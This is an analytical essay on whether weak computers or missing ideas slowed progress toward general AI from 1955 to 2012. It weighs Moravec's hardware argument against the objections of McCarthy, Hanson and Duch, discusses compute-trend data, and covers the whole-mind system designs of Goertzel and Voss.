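# Computing power and the slow progress toward general AI

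## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. From the start, in the mid-1950s, many of its researchers wanted general AI, a machine able to learn and act across the range of tasks a person can. For more than half a century they failed to build one, though they did build programs that played chess, proved theorems, or read printed text, each useless outside its own job. One explanation is that the computers were far too weak. Rival explanations hold that the computers were powerful enough, or nearly so, and that researchers lacked the right ideas, the huge stock of everyday knowledge that a person draws on, or a workable way of joining separate abilities into one mind.

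The dispute is as old as the field's name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, studying how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group might make a significant advance on one or more of those problems, though later retellings sometimes turn this into a promise to crack intelligence in one summer. The first topic on their list was the computer itself. They granted that existing machines might have too little speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

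Their optimism was reasonable. A computer of the 1950s could do as much arithmetic as thousands of people, and by the 1970s programs performed logical inference and played games at modest human levels, according to the essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written by the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1978, describes what programs could do by then. They could follow typed English if the grammar and vocabulary stayed small, pick out spoken commands from a list of a hundred words, and tell whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. The great disappointments were seeing, hearing and common sense, which take people no effort. Twenty years later, in *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) could point to machines that read text, recognised speech or drove themselves across the country, but no single machine did all three.

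The turn is usually dated to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical settings) trained on graphics chips. Large language models, which came out of the same line of work, are much bigger networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. A single one can translate, write computer code and discuss history. The question is therefore mainly why progress was slow from 1955 to about 2012.

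As of late November 2026, the best AI models can do many kinds of work, but people still disagree about whether any of them is general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one model that fills in forms, researches online, analyses scientific data, and builds and tests websites. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He found it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by how long the tasks they can do would take a person. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a figure of about one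 work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that people may one day date the creation of general AI to GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, that model scored 99.9% with one set of supporting software and 62.7% with a neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

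Whatever they are called, these models are far more general than any AI system built before 2012. The old question is now easier to work on because we can compare the earlier failures with them.

### Minds and units

Whether a machine counts as general AI depends on what it can do. A whole-mind system is defined by its builders' aim, which is to combine perception, memory, reasoning, learning and action in a single program. The whole-mind systems of the twentieth century all fell short of general AI. Language models come closer, but they began as text predictors that nobody had planned as complete minds.

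Many whole-mind systems use a cognitive architecture, a fixed design for how the parts store knowledge and work together. A well-known example is Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began building at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. On each cycle, it compares these rules with a short-term description of the present situation. The rules that fit propose actions, and the program picks one. The cycle stays the same when rules are added for a new task.

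The older literature measures computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a value from memory. By Moravec's figures, personal computers ran at about 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997.

Modern AI needs a different unit, because most of the computation in neural networks is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation). FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, much like litres and litres per minute. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, does 10^21 FLOP. There is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s, since a single instruction on a recent chip can trigger many operations at once. That alone makes comparisons between 1960 and the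 present rough.

### Transistors, prices and budgets

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. People often use the name loosely for the falling price of computing, which causes confusion in this dispute.

How much useful computing a set of transistors provides depends on how the chip is designed. Moravec estimated that the special-purpose chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked out chess moves like a computer of 3 million MIPS. He put its general-purpose part at only 1,000 MIPS, and a different task, such as understanding speech, would have had to run on that part.

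Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys. It depends on transistor counts, but also on production volumes and competition between makers, and its rate of improvement has differed from decade to decade. A research group's computing power is price-performance multiplied by the money it has, so a smaller budget can cancel out an improvement in price-performance. A million-dollar machine that delivers one instruction per second per dollar runs at 1 MIPS, and so does a ten-thousand-dollar workstation that delivers a hundred. Price-performance has risen a hundredfold, but the researcher at the workstation has no more computing power than before. Moravec thinks this is roughly what happened to AI between 1960 and 1990. Checking whether he is right requires knowing what machines AI researchers had, which a chart of Moore's law doesn't show.

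### Running, training, experimenting

"The computers were too weak" can mean that they were too weak to run a finished mind. This report calls the computing needed for that "running compute". Computer vision is the clearest example. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* reports that on 1 MIPS machines, one picture filled the memory, scanning it took seconds, and serious analysis took hours. Human vision does more than that many times a second. If "hours" means three hours and "many times" means ten, the machines were too slow by a factor of about 100,000, and a robot could not rely on them to avoid obstacles. This is the low end of the range Moravec gave in 1978, when he judged computers to be a hundred thousand to a million times too slow. His estimate is hardly independent support, since he was working from the same experience with the same sort of machine.

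Training compute is the computation needed to teach the system. It can be out of reach even when running the system takes little computation. Suppose a program needs a billion examples to learn its job and spends a million instructions on each. Training then takes 10^15 instructions, which is nearly 32 years at 1 MIPS but under twelve days at 1,000 MIPS. Once trained, the program might answer a question in a second on the 1 MIPS machine, so someone who saw it running there would wrongly conclude that the machine had been fast enough to train it.

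Then there is experimental compute, the computing that goes into trying out designs, most of which fail. A group whose test run takes a week gets about fifty attempts in a year; a group whose run takes an hour gets fifty in just over two days. Moravec describes computer chess in these terms: researchers arrived at a handful of good ideas by trial and error among a larger number of possibilities. Trials are still precious. In the survey that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents, the company's researchers said what they would trade to keep their AI coding assistants for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing. (These were answers to a hypothetical question. Nobody had to hand anything over.)

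Experimental compute makes the dispute harder to settle because it makes a shortage of computing hard to distinguish from a shortage of ideas. If researchers need a hundred trials to find a good method, and each trial occupies their department's only machine for a week, they will find the method about two years late. A historian would be correct to say that the field lacked both the idea and the computing power during those two years.

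### Necessary, sufficient, pacing

Someone who blames the computers may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one of them often leaves the others standing.

The claim that more compute was necessary means that no program could have produced general AI on the machines researchers then had. Decades of failure cannot prove this, because the claim also covers programs that nobody has written. A broadly capable program that ran at a useful speed on, say, a workstation from 1990 could refute it. But if the program had learned its abilities in a modern data centre, it would show only that the 1990 machine had enough compute to run it, not that machines of the time had enough to train it. The compute needed also depends on the method, and it falls with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less computing. The claim that general AI was impossible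 on a 1990 machine by any method is therefore much stronger than the claim that it was impossible by any method that people in 1990 had a fair chance of finding.

The word "sufficient" can mislead here. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* sums up the opposing camp as holding that computer hardware is already sufficient and that unsolved conceptual problems stand in the way. That camp denies that more compute was necessary, which is close to the opposite of claiming that more compute was sufficient.

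That claim has a bold form and a mild one. In the bold form, the programs of 1970 or 1990 would have been general AI if only they had run on faster machines. This can be tested by running an old program on a modern computer. If it makes the same mistakes, only faster, the bold form is wrong about that program. In the mild form, new ideas may be needed too, but they will come soon after the machines are available. A long period in which researchers had plenty of computing power and came no nearer to general AI would count against the mild form, but its defenders need to put a number on "soon" first, since otherwise they could always call the period too short. Few people seem to need the bold form. Moravec, the best-known advocate of the hardware explanation, credits the rise of computer chess to good ideas (stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions) as well as to faster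 search.

He does claim that compute was the pacing factor, meaning the input whose growth sets the speed of progress, though other inputs are needed too. A bakery with plenty of flour and idle bakers can make only as much bread as its ovens allow. Adding ovens increases output until flour runs short and becomes the pacing factor. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claims that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware. The Dartmouth proposers disagreed. They accepted that their computers might be too small, which is compatible with compute being necessary, but denied that this was the chief obstacle.

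The pacing claim is the most useful of the three for explaining slow progress, and the most evidence bears on it. It would be weaker if AI had advanced quickly while researchers' computing power stood still, if AI had stalled while their computing power grew, or if a branch of AI with a thousand times the computing power of its neighbours had progressed no faster than they did. Its defenders also have to say whose computer counts, since the largest machine anyone in the field can use may be thousands of times more powerful than the typical researcher's.

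A match between the two curves does not by itself show that computing power set the pace. Chess programs rose from a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to over 2700, world-champion level, in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. The pacing claim predicts this. But chess programmers were also collecting ideas during those forty years, and a steady supply of ideas would have produced much the same curve. Progress in chess may also have led to more computing power, because success attracts money and money buys computers. Moravec himself notes that the prestige of chess drew in the resources of major computer companies. Separating these explanations requires cases where computing power grew and ideas did not, or the reverse.

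## The case that AI research was starved of computing power

Moravec's explanation grew out of his work on robot vision. At Stanford in the early 1970s, he was programming a computer to judge depth from pairs of pictures, and he saw that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even this in real time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that this conclusion went against the prevailing view in the field. His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, held that existing computers were good enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

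By 1998 the argument had two parts. The first was that general computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, yet an individual AI program had about 1 MIPS in 1990, roughly the same as in 1960. The second was that wherever programs did get faster machines, they soon managed tasks that people had considered hopeless. If both parts are right, the disappointing results of those decades are poor evidence of whether the ideas were any good, because nobody had tried them on adequate machines.

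### Thirty years at one MIPS

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. A common one was the IBM 704, which provided what Moravec calls a good fraction of a MIPS and cost about as much as a supercomputer did in 1998. The first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed people by 1960. But the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and the US government kept funding AI at a moderate level in case it suddenly worked. This funding bought medium-sized machines at a few million dollars each, such as the PDP-1 and PDP-6 from Digital Equipment Corporation, which also ran at a fraction of a MIPS.

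Military research money shrank sharply as the Vietnam war ended, and the laboratories sought small grants from science agencies and industry. They used the aging PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS, for almost all of the 1970s. Late in the decade, Digital gave Stanford a 1.5 MIPS successor, the KL-10, because the laboratory had contributed to its design. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more groups were sharing it. Many bought a VAX, which gave 1 MIPS for $100,000. By the middle of the decade a researcher could have a Sun-3 workstation, which gave about 1 MIPS for $10,000, and in 1990 a personal computer gave 1 MIPS for $1,000.

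Each time prices fell, researchers bought smaller machines shared by fewer people, until everyone had their own computer. After that they had little reason to keep buying cheaper machines, and better chips finally gave them more speed. According to Moravec, the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998.

*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* blames the shortage of computing power mainly on money, but also on habit. It complains that researchers had stopped saying their machines were too small, partly for fear that funders might decide AI was impractical. As a result, it argues, the field had settled for weaker computers than it had to. The largest scientific computers of 1978 were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 and cost around $10 million, against half a million for a new PDP-10. Each instruction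 therefore cost about a fifth as much on the larger machine, but a laboratory had to raise the full $10 million to buy one.

The 100,000-fold figure measures growth in price-performance, and the largest single machines improved less. The figure follows from Moravec's doubling times of two years in the 1960s and 1970s and eighteen months in the 1980s, which give about 16.7 doublings in thirty years, or a factor of 104,000. By Moravec's figures, a supercomputer in 1990 did about a billion calculations per second, or 1,000 MIPS. A laboratory that had kept its privileges from the 1950s would therefore have had a computer about a thousand times as powerful as the one it actually used.

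Ordinary AI machines reached 1,000 MIPS in 2000, according to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later caption to Moravec's chart of the period. By these figures, the freeze had put AI about ten years behind the best available hardware by 1990. That was a serious handicap, but it does not explain why nobody had general AI in 1990. Moravec thinks a human mind needs about 100 million MIPS. If he is right, even without the freeze, a laboratory with a 1,000 MIPS supercomputer in 1990 would have had only 1/100,000 of the computing power it needed.

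### Was the freeze real?

*The relationship between matter and life* (Brooks 2001), published in *Nature*, gives nearly the same history. Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), writes that between about 1975 and the early 1990s the industry used the whole benefit of Moore's law to replace shared mainframes with desktop machines for many more users. By his account, a single scientist had little more computing power at the end than at the start, though it cost a thousand times less. Moravec's prices fall by the same factor, from a million dollars in the 1970s to a thousand in 1990. However, Brooks covers only half of the thirty years and gives no measurements. Since he built robots too, his is best treated as a second account from the same sort of laboratory.

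Papers from the time are better evidence, because they were written before anyone could know how things would turn out. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, treats the KA model of the PDP-10 as typical of the computers at a major AI centre and puts its speed at roughly a million instructions per second. He reports that a simple operation, subtracting the local average from each point of a picture, took at least ten seconds on a picture of only 256 by 256 points.

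The same papers suggest that the computing power available to AI research grew more than Moravec later showed. McCarthy replied to Moravec's 1976 paper in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He estimated that a vision job taking 160,000 seconds on the KA would take 32,000 on the KL-10. If the KL-10 ran at 1.5 MIPS, as Moravec says, this fivefold gain implies that the KA ran at about 0.3 MIPS, so "just under 1 MIPS" seems too high.

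The chart also leaves out the effect of time-sharing, in which many people use one computer by turns. Moravec estimated in 1976 that it left each user about a tenth of the machine, so someone who gave up a share of a PDP-10 for a private Sun-3 in 1985 got perhaps ten times as much computing power in practice. Moravec's prices are rough as well. In 1976 he thought that $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat less powerful than the KA, but in 1998 he dated that price to 1990. These problems aren't enough to undo the freeze, because a gain of ten or even thirty times over three decades is still tiny beside 100,000.

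Data on early learning programs are harder to reconcile with this argument. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of milestone systems, including 19 from between 1952 and 2010. In the trend fitted to those 19, compute doubles every 21.3 months. That is an increase of about 120,000 times between 1960 and 1990, almost exactly the growth that Moravec says AI missed. An addendum to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a similar doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012, with little effect from the field's booms and busts.

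Both accounts can be true, because training compute is speed multiplied by time. A program can use more computing on the same machine by running for longer, and the early learning programs could be run for much longer. The fitted line passes through about 700,000 FLOP in 1960, 34 million in 1970 and 84 billion in 1990. If each operation takes one instruction, a 1 MIPS machine needs less than a second for the 1960 figure, about half a minute for the 1970 figure and just under a day for the 1990 figure. Real programs need several instructions per operation, so the 1990 figure might take a week. Individual systems also lie well off the line. A table by Epoch AI lists 430 million FLOP for Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program at IBM, which would take the same machine about seven minutes at one instruction per operation.

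This is consistent with the freeze, but it weakens the claim that the freeze held everything back. If a leading learning program of 1970 needed only minutes of machine time, a slow processor did not keep it small. That inference is uncertain, because Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run, not the trials before it, and warn that their dataset is biased and likely to contain mistakes. Nineteen systems in 58 years is also a very small sample, most AI programs of the period did not learn at all, and small memories may have kept runs short however fast the processor was. Still, most likely slow machines hurt robot vision from the start, since a robot can't wait a day to process each picture, and began to hurt learning programs only towards 1990, when training runs already took days and could not get much longer.

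If a shortage of computing power had held learning programs back, one would expect them to grow faster once the freeze ended. Moravec estimates that the machines used for AI improved a thousandfold between 1990 and 2000, but the fitted line rises only about fiftyfold in that decade. The acceleration that Sevilla and colleagues found came around 2010. Since then, the training compute of the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). With so few data points, an earlier acceleration could have been missed. But on the available evidence, people who built learning programs did not rush to use the faster machines of the 1990s, which counts against the claim that they were starved of computing power.

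### What each speed could do

For the second part of his argument, Moravec ranks tasks, mostly from computer vision, by how fast a computer must be to do them in real time.

| Speed | Ability | Where Moravec finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Pick out simple features | Tracking a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
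| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features | Roads, on the long trips of the Navlab self-driving vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse picture of three-dimensional space | Several stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs for picking parts out of a bin |

The lower three rungs are based on machines that worked at those speeds. The upper two are estimates, since hardly any robot had that much computing power in 1998. Moravec based the top estimate on slow demonstrations, in which bin-picking programs took about an hour on a 10 MIPS computer. That is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000 MIPS machine would execute in 3.6 seconds.

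He also thinks that speed changes which methods are worth using. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were trimmed by hand for efficiency. At 100 MIPS, a program can compare its input with many hypotheses, but it then has more settings than a programmer can adjust, so a program that learns the settings does better. Programs for reading printed text followed this pattern. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and they used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. After computers passed 100 MIPS, new programs could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and later ones learned everything.

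His other example is speech recognition. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which could transcribe any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. The group had trained its word detectors on hundreds of hours of recordings of volunteers.

If the freeze caused the slow progress, a branch of AI that escaped it should have done better, and Moravec's example is chess. A strong chess machine was good advertising, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored the game, and the top programs competed on supercomputers or on special hardware of similar power. In March 1977, a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota Open against expert players, running on a Control Data computer about twenty times as fast as any that chess programs had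 used before.

Brooks says the essential ideas of Deep Blue were already in MacHack, a 1965 program that could process only a few thousand moves a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Kasparov said Deep Blue played as though it had a plan, although it had no planning stage, only a deeper and faster search than the versions he had played in the late 1980s.

Chess illustrates the case for computing power well but does not isolate its effect. By Moravec's own account, the game attracted talented programmers and machine designers as well as computers. His chart also rates special-purpose chess machines at the speed a general-purpose computer would need to imitate them, so part of the "speed" at the top of the curve reflects ingenious circuit design. Chess also rewards search. Brooks pointed out in 2001 that Go has so many possible moves that even a computer as powerful as a brain would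 not play it well by brute-force search alone. Forty years of the same hardware and the same method applied to Go would have produced a much less encouraging curve.

### Hanson's and Duch's objections

Moravec published the essay in the *Journal of Transhumanism* in March 1998, and comments followed, with his replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Robin Hanson (1998), then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, began by asking whose computer was supposed to set the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If it was the best machine anyone in the field had, Moravec needed to say what that machine was between 1960 and 1990.

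Moravec answered that, outside a few exceptional areas, the best machines available for AI ran at little more than 1 MIPS. Most of the handful of supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Even the chess programs had only borrowed supercomputers that were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. Robotics groups wasted years on cheap special-purpose computers, which typically took five years to become usable, and by then an ordinary computer gave the same power for less money. Moravec had tried the Connection Machine, one of the big parallel machines, and got about 40 MIPS out of it when his desktop workstation gave 20.

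This answers the question, though part of it doesn't fit his own history. He says that the few millions spent on AI over the decades, even if pooled, would not have bought a serious supercomputer. Yet he also writes that single laboratories bought million-dollar machines and that the centres of the 1950s had the largest computers in existence.

On the question of firing people, Moravec calculated that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have multiplied individual computing power by a hundred, which is worth about seven years if speeds double yearly. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, on Moravec's logic, the remaining researchers would still come out ahead, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear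 if someone gave a few researchers enormous computing power overnight, but he still thought computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances". A few days later he sent a small model of staffing, in which he concluded that ten researchers could not do enough trial and error however good their machines were.

I think that reply is sensible, but it narrows the claim. Computing power determines the pace of progress only while enough people are trying things, so anyone applying the claim to 1975 has to show that researchers then had more ideas than they had machine time to test. Moravec believed from experience that this was true of robot vision, but he offered no evidence that it was true of other fields.

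Hanson's more fundamental objection is that Moravec's examples may be unrepresentative. The fields in which ability had tracked computer speed were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power limited progress there, and had chosen fields they thought were limited by how much their programs knew. If they were right, Moravec's claim was bound to hold in the fields he cited, and those fields are no evidence about the rest of AI.

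Moravec replied that McCarthy, Newell, Simon and their followers had made a giant mistake in thinking they could get full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of thought. He thought most human intuition is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also determine how fast that knowledge could be collected. Moravec never fully answered, but he wrote that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had done so far, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

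Hanson had the stronger argument in 1998. Moravec had conceded that knowledge was a separate ingredient, and he had no evidence that it would arrive when the hardware did. Later events have given Moravec's view more support. Language models gain much of their everyday knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, which takes a great deal of computing, so a field can be limited by knowledge and computing power at once. But they also needed text in digital form, which no processor could have supplied in 1975.

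Wlodzislaw Duch, who ran a computational intelligence laboratory at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, objected to the emphasis on speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, he wrote, but not much came of it. In his view, an intelligent machine needed both speed and the proper structure. The structure was fairly simple for chess, harder for Go, and harder still for everyday thinking, where researchers had to work out how to represent complex knowledge, time and space, and perhaps how to give the machine a body.

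Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's, whereas he estimated that AI was short of computing power by a factor of a hundred million. He added that robots which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were now driving across the country. He also argued that trial and error could find the structure Duch wanted, since evolution had found it in small steps, each useful in itself.

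The mouse example vividly argues that more computing power was necessary, which Duch had already granted. It doesn't address the second condition, because whales have bigger brains than people and don't do algebra. The robots are more relevant because they progressed quickly soon after computers improved. But researchers in the 1990s had better methods as well as better computers, which is the most obvious objection to the whole argument.

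### When speed and methods rise together

Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, asked Moravec, "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec's reply dealt with benchmarks and brain tissue and mostly didn't address the question. His ladder doesn't show how much they matter either, because each of its lower rungs represents a date as well as a speed, and the programs on the higher rungs used methods that earlier programmers did not have. Sphinx II, for example, had learned from hundreds of hours of speech, and it differed from programs on a 1 MIPS machine of 1975 in method, data and speed.

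Two of Brooks's examples give some idea of how much this matters. He says that David Marr and Ellen Hildreth needed ten minutes of computer time in the late 1970s to find the edges in one image, whereas vision systems in 2001 tracked several moving objects at 30 images a second. That is 18,000 times as many images in the same time. Moravec's chart shows computers becoming about a thousand times faster over that period. The remaining factor of 18 must come from better methods, special hardware, smaller images or the difference between the two tasks. This rough calculation suggests that faster computers account for most of the improvement in this case but leave a substantial part unexplained.

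The freeze in machine speed should help show whether ideas alone could advance the field, because researchers kept having ideas while speed stayed nearly constant for decades. In some areas the field did advance. By Moravec's own account in 1978, a ten-year effort at MIT had produced Mathlab, a program that did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people, and Samuel's checkers program could occasionally beat champions. So his later statement that AI "marked time" for thirty years is too strong. Progress stalled mainly in seeing, hearing and common sense. Moravec's explanation, a lack of computing power, is convincing for seeing and hearing, since the raw data alone would swamp a 1 MIPS machine. Hanson's objection has force for common sense, and the history of machine speeds doesn't settle it.

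Even a clear case of missing ideas can be hard to tell from a lack of computing power. In 2001 Brooks gave a shortage of computing power as one of four possible reasons why models of living things kept disappointing their builders. Another was that researchers had a few settings wrong. For example, he wrote, neural networks might work better with five layers of artificial neurons than with the usual three, but this seemed unlikely because somebody would have stumbled on it by then. By 2010, as Sevilla and colleagues note, Cireşan and colleagues had built networks with up to nine hidden layers and were substantially beating earlier results at reading handwritten digits. Perhaps nobody had stumbled on deep networks because nobody knew how to train them, or because each attempt took too long on the machines of the time.

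Running a fixed program slowly tests whether computing power is the obstacle more cleanly than any correlation does, as McCarthy saw in 1976. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that only the machines were lacking. McCarthy called this "simply false". He pointed out that, by Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 should take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to do everything the human visual system does to one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if the solution was known, Moravec could demonstrate it on a single picture.

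I think McCarthy is right to reject the bold form of the claim. Nobody had a program that would have seen like a person if it had run a million times faster. But his arithmetic also shows why Moravec felt starved of computing power. Getting such a program to work takes many attempts, and fifty attempts at 44 hours each would take about three months of uninterrupted running on a computer the whole laboratory shared.

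## The case that whole-mind systems had to wait for better machines

Moravec argued mostly from single abilities, such as seeing or playing chess. Ben Goertzel, who has been building whole-mind systems since the 1990s, thinks weak computers held back projects like his the most. A researcher with a slow machine could still get results by picking one ability and trimming the program to fit, but someone who wanted all the abilities in one program didn't have that option. On this view, the shortage of computing power delayed general AI and also discouraged people from working on it.

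### Parts that only make sense together

Goertzel (2001) made this argument in *The Webmind AI Engine* that April, days after his company, Webmind Inc., had run out of money. He argued that a complete system needs a lot of memory and processing power, more than any of its parts would need alone, because it must perceive, act, remember, form new ideas and study itself. He wrote that it is also hard to debug because each part "gains its meaning largely from its interaction with the other parts".

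A whole-mind system also needs far more computing power for experiments than a program with one ability, because its parts are hard to test separately. Programmers normally test a large program piece by piece, which works because they know in advance what each piece should produce. This doesn't work for a part that proposes new concepts. A good concept is one that the reasoning part can use later, so nobody can tell whether it is good until the reasoning part is running too, with a decent stock of knowledge to reason about. Each test therefore takes as much computing power as running the whole system.

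Goertzel added that the best way to build an ability by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. If so, researchers can't build a mind by connecting the best specialised programs.

Goertzel concluded from this that AI theory had become too well adapted to "the era of weak computers" and had split into narrow specialities, each concerned with one aspect of the mind. This partly answers Hanson's point that many AI researchers avoided problems limited by computing power. Goertzel could reply that they avoided these problems because their computers were weak, and that the lack of ideas about whole minds therefore resulted from the hardware.

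He gave little evidence for this, and specialisation has other causes. Physics and medicine split into specialities without any shortage of computers. The same article also gives a different explanation from Peter Voss, who also built whole-mind systems. Voss estimated that 80% of AI researchers did not want to work on general intelligence, that journals and funders pushed 80% of the rest into other work, and that 80% of those who remained had the wrong basic ideas. That leaves 0.8% of the field, nearly all of whom lacked the resources to carry out their plans. The percentages are not measurements, but in Voss's explanation computing power could matter only at the last step, as one of several resources researchers might lack.

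By 2001, Goertzel thought that hardware was, for the first time, "barely adequate" for a comprehensive AI system and would keep getting better.

In 2012, in a reply to an essay by the physicist David Deutsch, he still named weak hardware as the main obstacle. He allowed that existing machines might be enough to run a general AI, but now complained that they made experiments slow. He also blamed poor funding and what he called the "integration bottleneck", the difficulty of combining many methods so that they work closely together. This argument about hardware is easier to defend because it no longer depends on a guess about how much computing a finished mind needs. It is also harder to test, because however fast the machines were, faster ones would have sped up the experiments.

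### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel calls the integration he has in mind cognitive synergy. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines it as several cognitive processes in one system that help each other get past bottlenecks. When one method gets stuck on a problem, another that works differently takes over or supplies a hint. According to Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) in *OpenCog Hyperon*, the brain does the same thing by translating a problem from one kind of memory into another when it gets stuck.

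Logical reasoning, for example, gets stuck because the rules of logic don't determine which facts are worth combining. A program with 10,000 facts can form about 50 million pairs, and most of them yield nothing useful. Suppose a second process tracks which facts tend to come up together and links each fact to its 20 closest associates. If the reasoning process tries only linked pairs, it has about 100,000 to check, 500 times fewer. Any useful conclusions can then improve the links. According to *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), the Webmind system worked this way. One set of processes found loose associations, which guided the reasoning. Another set created new concepts by a method modelled on evolution, and the reasoning process then evaluated them.

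If synergy works, an integrated system needs less computing for a given result than its parts would need separately. So when a whole-mind system runs hundreds of times too slowly, the computer may be too weak or the parts may not be helping each other, and the builders can't tell which from the slowness alone.

Pei Wang, Webmind's director of research and one of the system's main designers, defined intelligence roughly as the ability to work and adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition, every mind is short of computing power and is intelligent because it copes with the shortage. This leaves even less room for blaming the hardware, since a good design on a poor computer should still produce a dim but general mind, a bit like an animal's.

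### Voss and the right design

Voss set out to build such a system. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) claimed that, given the right design, the hardware and software of the day were adequate for practical general AI. He and Goertzel both wanted one integrated system and thought that most AI research was on the wrong track, so their disagreement about hardware isn't just a by-product of different goals.

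Voss hoped to manage with less computing power by aiming first at roughly the abilities of an animal, leaving language, abstract thought and formal logic for later. His prototypes were to have low resolution and small capacity, since he only wanted them to prove the principle. They would start with a few basic skills and learn the rest, so nobody would have to load them with a huge database. He also wanted to keep everything the system learned in a single network. Webmind, by contrast, was made of loosely connected agents, and Voss warned that such designs often suffered from "massive communication bottlenecks".

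Voss admitted that making a system general weakens its performance at any particular task. He wrote that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its builders had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. This is hard to reconcile with his claim about hardware. By Moravec's estimates, the common machines of 2000 were still ten times too slow to find objects in clutter. If a specialised program could not see well on such a machine, a general one would see worse. Voss could answer that an animal-level system doesn't need good sight to count as general. He thought processing and storage would limit how much a well-designed system could learn, but not whether it could learn new kinds of things.

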